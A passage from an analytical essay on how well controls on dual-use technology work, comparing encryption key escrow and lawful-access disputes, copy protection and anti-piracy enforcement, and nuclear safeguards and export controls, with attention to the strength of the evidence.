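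When a call began, the two phones agreed on a new key for it. Each chip then transmitted that key, encrypted with U, along with its serial number. Police with a court order could read the serial number, collect both strings from the agencies, rebuild U and decrypt the call. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's general counsel, recalls Vice President Gore saying that the plan "elegantly addresses the issue".

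In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that Clipper users could defeat the government's access and keep the strong encryption. Because Clipper was voluntary, criminals could also use something else, such as PGP. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a classified 1992 report in which the FBI argued for prohibiting any encryption investigators could not read in real time. Clipper itself was only mildly coercive, but to reach careful criminals the government would have had to ban its competitors.

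In July 1996 the administration proposed that private companies hold the keys instead, and renamed the idea key recovery. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop it in return for easier exports, and more than fifty eventually joined. Their commitment was doubtful. Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA Data Security, a member of the alliance, wrote in September 1997 that the plan was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives".

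Jarvis and Martin date the end of the escrow policy to late 1997, although a key-recovery condition stayed in the export rules for another year. After interviewing eleven participants in the dispute, they concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign markets was probably decisive. Companies argued that nobody abroad would buy a product that the US government could unlock. The European Commission rejected escrow in October 1997, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor".

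The evidence for this is reasonable but thin. The interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and one of them, Richard George of the NSA, thought that court rulings and public anger over privacy mattered more. Baker also doubts that the companies' argument was sound. He suggests that the keys for products sold in Turkey could have been held there, under Turkish courts, but says nobody looked at the question closely. The timing does support Jarvis and Martin, since Blaze published his finding three years before the policy ended and the court cases were still unresolved.

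If they are right, Clipper's failure is weak evidence about brittleness. Clipper lost political support before the government built up a large store of keys, so nobody found out whether such a store would have been safe.

### The cryptographers' objections

*The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998; first published in 1997), a report by eleven cryptographers and security experts including Blaze, begins with what governments were asking for. Officials wanted access to nearly all encrypted data, without the user's knowledge, at any hour and within two hours of a request. A business that keeps spare keys needs none of this, because it can lock them in a bank safe deposit box and tell its employees that it has them.

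Abelson and colleagues argued that these requirements would make any key escrow system dangerous, whatever its design. Secret access hides misuse from the user, the person otherwise most likely to notice it. Fast access requires connecting the key store to a network that thousands of officials can reach. A store of everyone's keys is also worth far more to a thief than any one user's key. Each encrypted message would also have to identify where its key was kept, which would help thieves find it.

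Splitting keys, as Clipper did, makes them harder to steal, but it does not protect against a false request, because every keyholder would be obeying what looked like a valid order. If 1,000 agencies could ask for keys, and a criminal or a crooked officer got a false request through each agency only once in a hundred years, there would still be ten wrongful releases a year on average. In 2021 hackers posing as police reportedly got customers' addresses and phone numbers from Apple and Meta. Each wrongful key release exposes a single user, which makes escrow porous. Escrow is also brittle, because a theft of the whole key store would expose every user at once.

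When American and British officials renewed their demands, all eleven experts and four colleagues wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), which concluded that mandatory access would do more damage than it would have done in the 1990s. Many systems now use forward secrecy, creating a new key for each conversation and then deleting it, so that someone who steals a phone's keys today cannot read last year's messages. Mandatory access would force companies to keep something that unlocks those old messages.

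They also thought that adding access to millions of interacting apps would create flaws that were hard to find. A single app can have users in a hundred countries. If a British company gives British police access to messages, China can demand the same access to its own citizens' messages, and the company has no technical reason to refuse.

These arguments show that access has drawbacks, but not how large they are. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 1998 that they were not addressing how much access might help the police. Jarvis and Martin write that officials in the 1990s may have accepted the added weakness as a fair tradeoff.

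### Athens and Salt Typhoon

Phone companies have built wiretap interfaces, so there is some evidence from actual use. From about August 2004, intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's. The Ericsson switches that routed calls already contained functions for lawful wiretaps. Vodafone had not bought the software for managing those functions, which would have recorded their use. The intruders planted a program that switched the functions on, hid itself, and copied the calls to prepaid phones. The program was discovered in early 2005, after a fault in it stopped some text messages from arriving.

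The method of the tapping is well established, but no court has determined who was responsible. A Greek judge issued an arrest warrant in 2015 for a former official at the American embassy. The case strongly supports the prediction that outsiders will use a built-in access function. The failure was fairly contained, since the intruders listened to about a hundred people rather than all of Vodafone's customers.

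The second case is larger and less clear. In the United States, a 1994 law requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024, newspapers reported that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American carriers and reached the systems used for these wiretaps. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed in November that hackers working for China had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

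The claim that the 1994 law caused the breach is an inference. Government advisories describe hackers getting into network equipment through known flaws that operators had not patched, and no public evidence shows that they got in through the wiretap systems. Carriers would keep call records for billing even without the law, but they held the court-ordered information to serve the police. China may have learned from that information which of its agents the FBI was watching, though officials have not said so.

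General neglect explains much of the Salt Typhoon hack. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government had been warned four years earlier that weak security in the phone networks was "perilous". After the hack, the Federal Communications Commission adopted new safeguards but later withdrew them, according to *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill under which government and industry would write voluntary standards. A distributed defense would also have needed the same carriers to patch the same equipment.

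In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which the service that carries a message has no key to decrypt it. This encryption protects messages even if the carrier has been hacked, and it also prevents wiretaps from capturing them in readable form.

Neither case involved a master key, but a 2023 theft comes closer. Hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key, used it to pose as legitimate users, and read email at more than twenty organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft had not kept the key for police access, but the theft shows that even a leading technology company can lose a key that opens many accounts.

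### The case for access

Police and governments argue that courts have always been able to authorize searches. After the tribunal ruling on Apple in November 2026, a British government spokesperson told Martin (2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*) that a judge can authorize access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". On this view, elected governments rather than technology companies should decide how far privacy extends. Looking back on the 1990s, Baker thinks the NSA was right to expect serious criminal and terrorist misuse of strong encryption, and that the public is only starting to feel the effects.

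When a child abuser goes free because nobody can read the evidence, the harm is real, but it is much harder to establish how often this happens. In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had badly overstated the number of phones it could not open, claiming almost 7,800 when the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still a lot of phones, but the count does not show how many of the investigations failed.

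Critics often reply that criminals would switch to a service without escrow. This objection is strong for organized groups but weak for everyone else, because most people, including criminals, use whatever comes with their phone. American export controls worked for decades for the same reason. Officials from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply change services when they learned that access existed.

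A better reply is that police have other methods. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, which led to more than 6,500 arrests. When Apple refused to help unlock a terrorist's iPhone in 2016, the FBI reportedly paid outsiders who knew of a flaw. Hacking does not affect people who use other products, but it depends on flaws that the police have an interest in keeping secret, and small police forces often cannot afford it.

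The technical objections are also much weaker against some designs than others. If an escrowed key could be used only by someone holding the phone, the theft of every key would still be serious, but the thief would have to steal phones one by one to read the messages on them. Such a design would help police open seized phones, but not listen to live conversations or search data stored online. It also would not stop an abusive government from using the same keys on phones it takes from journalists.

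### Britain's order to Apple

The British dispute concerns data stored in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. By default, Apple holds the keys to much of this data and can hand it over when a court requires it. An optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the keys only on the customer's devices. In February 2025, Apple withdrew the feature in the United Kingdom after receiving a technical capability notice, a secret government order to maintain the ability to assist investigators.

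The tribunal's judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) describes what followed. Apple challenged the order in early 2025, and the government tried to keep even the existence of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. By October the *Financial Times* had reported a new order, issued in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Two members of Congress complained that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

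On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received an order, ruling that the government had not shown that confirming it would damage national security. The order's exact terms remain unpublished. The tribunal has not yet considered whether the order is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. Customers outside Britain could still turn on the feature as of November 21, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

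The order to Apple was precautionary, since it covered customers whom nobody suspected of anything. Parliament had authorized such notices in 2016, but for almost two years the government would not admit that it had used one against Apple, which made it hard for those customers to object. That secrecy brings the order closer to authoritarian control than a published rule, though Apple could challenge it before independent judges.

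The government has a fair point about brittleness. Apple has held the keys to most customers' iCloud data for years, and no theft of the whole set is publicly known. Under the order, Apple would keep a risk that most of its customers already bear. But customers who turned on the stronger feature had chosen to avoid that risk, and British customers no longer have that choice.

### Scanning private messages in Europe

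Since 2022 the European Union has been debating a law, which critics call Chat Control, against child sexual abuse material. Some supporters want software to check what people send, rather than access to encryption keys. Companies can search unencrypted messages themselves, but to check encrypted ones, the software would have to run on the user's phone before encryption, which is called client-side scanning.

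Scanning avoids the risk of a stolen key store but creates a different central point, the list of forbidden images or the program that judges them. Whoever controls the list could add political material to it, and every phone would then search for that too. Scanning would also examine the messages of people nobody suspects, whereas Clipper required a court order for each target.

Matching known images is the most reliable kind of scanning, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, calls it effective and privacy-preserving. Finding new images, or adults grooming children, relies on software estimates. By December 1, 2026, 594 researchers had signed a letter warning that such detection was unreliable (The Brussels Times, *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*, 2026).

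An interim law lets companies scan voluntarily, but not in end-to-end encrypted services. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. Member states want to make voluntary scanning permanent. At least nine of them want it to cover new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). The European Parliament would limit searches to specific suspects and require a judge's approval.

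In 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. However, the German bar association says a proposal from Ireland, which is chairing the talks for the member states, would remove the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association warns that this could lead to client-side scanning. Negotiators plan to finish on December 8, 2026, but still disagree on the main points. If they don't reach a deal, the interim law will remain in force until April 3, 2028.

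## Digital rights management

Digital rights management (DRM) uses encryption to protect a film from the person who bought it. She must be able to watch the film, so the manufacturer has to put the decryption key inside a player that she can take home and examine for as long as she likes. Encryption normally protects something two parties share from outsiders, and both parties want to keep the key secret. A bank and its customer, for example, could both be hurt if a thief got their key.

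The manufacturer can only hide the key, in a sealed chip or in deliberately confusing software. Copies can also come from sources other than the player. A studio employee may leak a film before anyone encrypts it, and in the early 2000s record labels sold encrypted downloads of songs that were also sold on unencrypted CDs.

### Break once, break everywhere

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers writing for themselves and not the company, is the classic account of this problem. It uses "darknet" to mean all the networks through which people pass copies around, from friends swapping tapes to file-sharing programs. The paper makes three assumptions: some users will always get a popular work in a form they can copy, people will copy it if that is possible and interesting, and users have fast connections to one another.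 If these hold, a lock can stop almost every buyer from copying a work and still fail, because those buyers can download copies released by a few experts.

The engineers called a system "break-once, break everywhere" if breaking one player teaches an attacker how to break all the others of its kind. Schneier's hotel locks have the same weakness. Satellite television is an extreme case, since millions of homes may need the same key at the same moment. Broadcasters limited the damage by changing keys every few seconds. A system is stronger if each player must be broken separately, but an expert who breaks one player can still release the films it plays.

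The damage from one break in a DRM system therefore depends on how fast copies spread. If copies reached every interested person instantly, even sophisticated DRM would be useless, as with the copyable gate in the worked example. If people could copy only within small, isolated groups of friends, even a weak system would work well, because each group would need its own expert to break it.

File sharing also had chokepoints. In the late 1990s, file sharers put songs on central servers, and copyright owners shut down many of these with threatening letters. Napster, which started in 1999, left the songs on its users' computers but kept a central index, so a court could order it to police the whole network. Its successor Gnutella had no central index, but most of its users downloaded without sharing anything, and a tiny fraction of the machines supplied most of the files. Lawyers could pursue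 the owners of those machines, much as an attacker targets a network's hubs.

Biddle and colleagues predicted that file sharing would survive even if lawsuits closed the global networks. Friends would swap files privately, and a few enthusiasts who belonged to several groups would pass popular titles from one group to another. The engineers also expected stronger DRM to cost sellers money, because a locked song is less useful than a free unlocked copy. They advised sellers to compete on convenience and price.

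Sharing survived, and much of it stayed in the open. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026) studied pirated video on the messaging app Telegram and estimated that it displaced about $8.17 billion in potential revenue from American productions. The estimate assumes that one in every hundred post views represents someone who watched without paying. If the true share were one in two hundred, the estimate would be half as large.

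### Laws against breaking locks

Congress had given DRM legal backing before the technology's best-known failure. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and distributing tools for doing so. Someone who deliberately does either for profit can go to prison for up to five years. The law can also apply to people with harmless aims, such as backing up a disc they own.

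In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released a program called DeCSS that removed the encryption from DVDs. He said he wanted to watch his discs on a computer running Linux, for which nobody sold a licensed player. The code spread to websites, newsgroups and T-shirts. Film studios sued *2600*, an American hacker magazine that had posted it, and won. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that computer code is speech, as another had held in Junger's case about encryption exports, but it upheld the ban because Congress had aimed it at what such programs do. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice.

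The studios could not change the encryption on millions of discs and players that people already owned, so the break was permanent. Yet Biddle and colleagues wrote three years later that the DVD had succeeded "beyond the wildest expectations of the industry", and sales kept growing for several more years. Film files were large, connections were slow, and a rental cost a few dollars, so most people did not bother to download films.

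The law had a clearer effect on researchers. In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to try to remove the hidden marks it planned to put in recordings. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and several colleagues succeeded, and they gave up the prize money so that they could publish. In April 2001 an official of the record industry's trade association warned them that they could face legal action under the 1998 law if they published, and they withdrew their paper from a conference. After they sued, the industry said it had never intended to take them to court. They presented the paper that August, and a judge later dismissed their suit.

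In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had come to Las Vegas to speak about the security of electronic books. His employer sold software that removed the books' protection. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him, and in 2002 a jury acquitted the company. A threat could delay research even when the case behind it was weak, as with the government's warnings to cryptographers in the 1970s.

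These delays could be dangerous, as the record company Sony BMG showed in 2005. Some of its CDs installed hidden copy-protection software on buyers' computers, while people who downloaded pirated copies of the albums were unaffected. *Guideline for the Production of Digital Rights Management (DRM)* (2023) recounts that Mark Russinovich, a software expert, found the program on his own machine and wrote that it "uses techniques commonly used by malware to mask its presence". Criminals soon used the same software to hide their own programs, and Sony BMG recalled millions of discs.

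J. Alex Halderman, a student of Felten's, had already found security flaws in copy protection on Sony BMG discs. He waited several weeks to publish while he consulted lawyers about the 1998 law. Here a central control weakened a distributed defense, the security of people's own computers, and delayed a researcher who could have warned them.

To allow for corrections to the law, Congress let the Librarian of Congress exempt certain uses from the ban on breaking locks every three years. In 2006 the Librarian exempted research on security flaws created by CD copy protection, and in 2015 exempted good-faith security research on many consumer devices, cars and medical implants. Exemptions expire unless the Librarian renews them, and they do not legalize the distribution of tools. In 2012 the Librarian let the exemption for unlocking mobile phones lapse for new phones, and Congress restored it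 two years later after a public campaign.

Companies also tried to use the law against competitors. A printer manufacturer sued a supplier of chips for rival toner cartridges, and a maker of garage-door openers sued a company that sold compatible remote controls. Appeals courts rejected both claims in 2004. The law was coercive and reached far beyond pirates, but legislatures and courts could narrow it, so it fell well short of authoritarian control.

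### Music without copy protection

The record labels removed DRM at different times, and *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang 2014) uses those differences to measure the effect of removing it. EMI removed DRM from its entire catalogue in April 2007, so unexpectedly that some people took the announcement for an April Fool's joke. Sony, Universal and Warner did not finish removing theirs until April 2009.

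Zhang collected monthly American sales of 5,864 albums by 634 artists and compared the change in EMI's online sales with that at the other three labels over the same period. The comparison controlled for fixed differences between albums, market-wide events, and each album's sales in shops. EMI's albums had shown no clear upward trend before the change.

Removing DRM increased digital music sales by about 10 percent. The published version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* reports a gain of 40 percent for albums that sold poorly, compared with 30 percent in the draft, and no benefit for the best sellers. Zhang argues that sharing helps people discover obscure music, while they already know the hits from the radio. Zhang tested this in the draft with artists who had also recorded for other labels. When EMI removed DRM from their EMI albums, sales of their less popular albums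 on other labels also rose, although those albums still had DRM.

Zhang's method gives an obscure album as much weight as a hit, so the 10 percent figure may overstate the gain in revenue. Albums that sold fewer than 50,000 copies in their first three years made up almost half of the sample but 2 percent of total sales. If sales rose only for those albums, a 40 percent increase would add less than 1 percent to the total. Barney Wragg, who ran EMI's digital operations, told Zhang that the company's digital sales rose by about 10 percent, but that increase was not measured against a comparison group.

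Music DRM would be hard to defend even if removing it did not increase sales, because it kept customers from moving songs freely between devices and the labels seem to have earned nothing from it. Wragg said that "there was never a form of DRM that can protect against flagrant piracy". One reason DRM could not prevent piracy was that the labels also sold music on unencrypted CDs. The evidence fits the prediction that sellers would do better without locks, at least for a product that people could already copy easily.

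### The first twelve weeks of a game

Games are easier to protect than songs. Once someone unlocks a song, it is a recording that any device can play. A game is a program that has to keep running, so its publisher can build in checks that are hard to remove. Biddle and colleagues expected this to help, although they noted that people had broken every such system up to then.

The best-known system is Denuvo, which an Austrian company sells to game publishers. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes how long its successive versions lasted. The first, in 2014, lasted about a month. A stronger one lasted about a year and a half, but by 2017 pirates were releasing games on the day they went on sale. Later updates made Denuvo effective again, and between 2020 and 2025 most protected games remained unbroken. In early 2026 pirates were again copying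 some new games on release day, one of them within an hour.

During the quiet years, apparently only two people were actively breaking Denuvo. Its success may have owed as much to this shortage of skilled opponents, which publishers could not control, as to the software itself. Still, each collapse was temporary because the company could sell a new version for the next game, a remedy unavailable for DVD players.

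William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated what the delay was worth. He studied 86 games with Denuvo released on the online store Steam between September 2014 and December 2022. His method, as quoted by TweakTown, relied on "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". If luck mostly determines when a game is cracked, games cracked early can be compared with similar games that were still protected.

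WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports on a study which found that a game cracked in its first week earned about 20 percent less in total than it would have with its protection intact. The loss was about 5 percent for a game cracked in its sixth week and close to zero for one cracked in its twelfth. Most people who will pay full price for a game do so soon after its release.

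Pirates choose which games to crack, so cracks may not be entirely random. heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* reports that expensive or well-reviewed games were not cracked sooner than others, which makes serious bias less likely. Publishers rarely reveal sales, so Volckmann inferred them from user reviews and player counts, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. He compared cracked games with uncracked ones, so his figures measure the loss from a crack. To decide whether Denuvo is worth buying, a publisher would have to subtract from that loss Denuvo's fees and the sales lost to customers who dislike it.

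Those customers have real complaints. Some games limit how many machines a buyer can activate or need regular contact with Denuvo's servers, and may stop working if the servers close. Many players say the software slows their games down, which the company denies. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that Volckmann himself saw "little justification" for keeping the software longer than three months. Some publishers later remove it.

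A lock that everyone expects to fail can therefore be worth buying for a game. The delay before it fails works like the adaptation buffer, except that the publisher only has to sell the game during that time, not prepare for what follows.

When the delay shrank, Denuvo turned to the courts. In September 2026 it sued an anonymous person known as voices38 for breaking the protection on 26 games (Van der Sar, *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). Denuvo does not own the games, so it relied on the 1998 law, which lets anyone harmed by a break sue. It will probably ask for account records from Valve, which runs Steam, and from Reddit and Discord. By the time it filed, voices38 had broken more games than the complaint listed. Later that month Tagliaferri reported in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* that another group had shut down after legal action,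 but that breaks were continuing. This fits the suspicion that a failing control becomes harsher, though the legal action targeted the people who broke the locks, not ordinary players.

### Blocking one site or many

Copyright owners can also try to slow the spread of copies without changing the lock. British courts have ordered internet providers to block pirate sites since 2011. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of blocking. Providers with 98 percent of the market blocked the Pirate Bay, then the most popular pirate site, in 2012. They blocked 19 more video sites in November 2013 and another 53 a year later.

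The blocks applied to almost everyone, so there was no unaffected group to use for comparison. Danaher and colleagues instead used browsing records to compare heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had hardly visited them, assuming that both groups' habits would otherwise have changed in parallel. For the 2014 round they had data on 24,620 people. Monthly visits to paid streaming services such as Netflix rose from 1.0 to 3.2 among the 122 heaviest users of the blocked sites, and from 1.5 to 2.2 among people who had rarely or never used them.

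A later paper by some of the same researchers applied the method to India and Brazil, as TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* describes.

| Round of blocking | Sites blocked | Visits to legal services | Visits to other pirate sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2012 | 1 | No lasting change | Rose |
| UK, 2013 | 19 | Up 8% | Fell for file-hosting sites only |
| UK, 2014 | 53 | Up 7% to 12% | Fell |
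| India, 2019 | 380 | Up 8.1% | No significant rise |
| India, 2020 | 173 | Up 3.1% | No significant rise |
| Brazil, 2021 | 174 | Up 5.2% | Rose |

Visits to the Pirate Bay fell by 80 to 95 percent, but its users moved to similar sites or used services that disguise their location. Danaher and colleagues think that blocking many sites worked better than blocking one because people then had to find and learn to use an unfamiliar site, and some found it easier to pay. A general fear of the law would explain the results less well, because in 2013 people cut their visits to file-hosting sites, which they usually reached through the blocked sites, but not to other kinds of pirate site.

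In the table, blocking many sites had more effect than blocking one, but the effect did not rise steadily after that, since blocking 53 sites did about as much as blocking 19. Timing may explain part of the British difference. Netflix had opened in Britain only in January 2012, so people who lost access to the Pirate Bay that spring had fewer legal services to turn to. The effects were also small in absolute terms. The British increase in 2014 was one extra session on a paid service per affected person every four to six months.

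Nobody knows how long the gains last. The British study followed people for only three months after each round, and TorrentFreak mentions an Italian study of more than two dozen sites in which users later returned to piracy. Hollywood's trade association has given millions of dollars to the research center behind the British, Indian and Brazilian studies. The researchers say the association has no control over their work, and they did publish the finding that blocking the Pirate Bay alone had failed.

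Other measures that Danaher and colleagues review also worked better when they were more forceful. Closing Megaupload, which stored enormous numbers of pirated files, raised studios' digital film revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent. When authorities closed Kino.to, a German site that only linked to files, new sites replaced it. A Swedish law that made it easier to sue file sharers increased music sales by 36 percent for six months, but sales returned to normal when enforcement slackened. But a study of six countries that sent warnings and penalties to file sharers found no increase in cinema revenue.

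Site blocking and lawsuits often became more effective as they became more coercive, unlike controls that become more intrusive as they stop working. This is a problem for critics who hope that harsher policies will always be less effective. To keep piracy down, a government would have had to block more sites, and keep blocking their replacements, for as long as people wanted free films.

### Why sellers are a special case

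A film studio or game publisher loses revenue when DRM fails. A 20 percent loss hurts, but a company can survive it, and the loss adds up across many people who might have paid but didn't. Average losses are therefore a fair measure of the harm, as they are for card fraud. They are not a fair measure for an engineered pandemic, where delaying an attacker by twelve weeks might be worthless.

A seller also has better reasons than a government to abandon a control that doesn't work. EMI could compare its sales before and after it dropped DRM, and its customers could complain or buy elsewhere. Officials who restrict a dangerous technology rarely see such clear results, and the people they restrict usually can't go elsewhere. Sellers can also offer something better than piracy. Much of the benefit from site blocking came from people who found Netflix easier than searching for another pirate site,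 but somebody looking for a weapon has no such legal substitute.

Other differences make DRM look more brittle than some controls on dual-use technology would be. Huge numbers of people want free films and games, and skilled people break locks for fun or reputation, so far more people try to break a DRM lock than try to get around a control on a technology that only a few dangerous people want. An unlocked film is also ready to watch, while a stolen nuclear weapon design can't be turned into a bomb without uranium or plutonium.

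## Nuclear safeguards

For more than fifty years, governments have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by tracking the enriched uranium and plutonium needed to build them.

### The treaty and the audit

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments began signing in 1968, has different rules for two groups of states. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate toward disarmament and not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other members promised to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they kept the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and could expect help from countries that already had the technology.

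The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). By June 2025 the IAEA had agreements in force with 191 states.

Safeguards work much like a financial audit. Iran, for example, has declared to the IAEA 22 nuclear facilities and one other site where it uses nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its Board of Governors, Iran has to provide accounts of its material and design information about its facilities, and give inspectors access to check both. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. Between visits, seals and cameras help to confirm that nothing has moved, and the agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record lapses, inspectors have to work out again how much material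 exists and where it is.

The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot seize material or arrest anyone. If its inspectors cannot account for nuclear material, its Board of Governors can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto a penalty, and these are the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

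Many countries have so little nuclear material that the audit barely affects them. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and drew conclusions about 175. The other 15 still had an early version of a simplified protocol for states with very little nuclear material.

### What the audit missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and for years inspectors correctly confirmed that its declared uranium was where it should be. Their audits covered only what Iraq chose to declare. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much broader powers, and they discovered that the government had been running a large secret nuclear weapons program, partly in buildings close to those they had been visiting.

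In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it gives the IAEA much more information about its nuclear research, industry and trade, and lets inspectors visit places the state has not declared as nuclear sites. The protocol is voluntary, and 144 states had one in force by June 2025. It is not in force in Iran, and the IAEA says it cannot give "credible assurance" that the country has no undeclared nuclear material.

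This fits part of the argument that coercion and brittleness grow together, because officials responded to a failure by asking to see more. But the new powers were fairly narrow. Each state could refuse them, and inspectors still dealt only with the nuclear industry and its suppliers.

### The suppliers' agreement

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the leading nuclear exporters made an arrangement separate from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India had never joined the treaty, and it had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. The exporters began to meet in 1975 and published common guidelines in 1978. Their group later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and now has 48 members.

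Iraq had bought much of the equipment for its secret nuclear weapons program from Western companies, so in 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group extended its guidelines to goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Its members also agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities.

The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group set its export rules without the buyers' consent, and they can make exceptions for friendly countries. In 2008, after the United States lobbied for it, the group exempted India from the requirement for full inspections, although India had nuclear weapons and refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

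### Nine states with nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy, arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine nations have them today.

| State | First test | Position under the treaty | Main outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Recognized | British and Canadian partners |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | Recognized | Espionage |
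| Britain | 1952 | Recognized | Wartime work with the United States |
| France | 1960 | Recognized | Limited |
| China | 1964 | Recognized | Soviet aid until about 1960 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined | French reactor |
| India | 1974 | Never joined | Canadian reactor |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined | Designs taken from Europe, Chinese aid |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, left in 2003 | Soviet training, Pakistani equipment |

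Some states also gave up nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia.

In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts only nine states known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He writes that all except Iraq and Syria chose or were persuaded to stop well short of a bomb. His count must leave out North Korea, which cheated as a member and then left to build weapons. Even with North Korea included, this is a good record for a treaty with about 190 members.

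Kennedy's warning is a poor standard for judging the regime, though. He was arguing for a policy, and nobody knows how many states would have built weapons without inspections or export controls. Most of the states that could have built them may never have wanted to.

### Could most states do without imports?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, doubts that supply controls explain much of the nonproliferation record. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and once-secret American and British government studies. Kemp and his colleagues also interviewed the technical directors of programs in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, which gives the number of programs as 21.

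Kemp concluded that technology was once a barrier but stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s, because many more countries had acquired the general industrial skills to make it, while the technology itself had hardly changed. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, which he thought many or most developing countries could now match. Jenkins gives a slightly different figure, 13 of 20 states that had built enrichment facilities without outside help.

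If Kemp is right, a chokepoint can widen even when nobody finds a shortcut. Ordinary economic development, which no export rule could have prevented, has widened this one more than new inventions, which have had less effect than expected. Acton recounts that an American laser-enrichment program ran for 27 years and cost more than $2 billion before the company in charge abandoned it in 1999.

Kemp's sample may make building centrifuges alone look easier than it is. It covers countries that had centrifuge programs, so it probably leaves out governments that gave up early because they could not buy what they needed. Some of the countries that managed alone, such as Italy and Sweden, were also rich and industrialized, which makes them weak evidence about what a poor country could do. Kemp's conclusion about developing countries is therefore partly an extrapolation.

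Kemp's finding makes it harder to explain the small number of nuclear-armed states by supply controls. Italy and Sweden stopped well before building a bomb, and he told MIT News that most countries with the capability had done the same. He attributes this restraint to their ties to the United States and other opponents of proliferation, the lack of a serious threat, and a widespread feeling that responsible countries do without nuclear weapons. He therefore wants governments to do more to address the security fears and hopes of prestige that lead states to want them.

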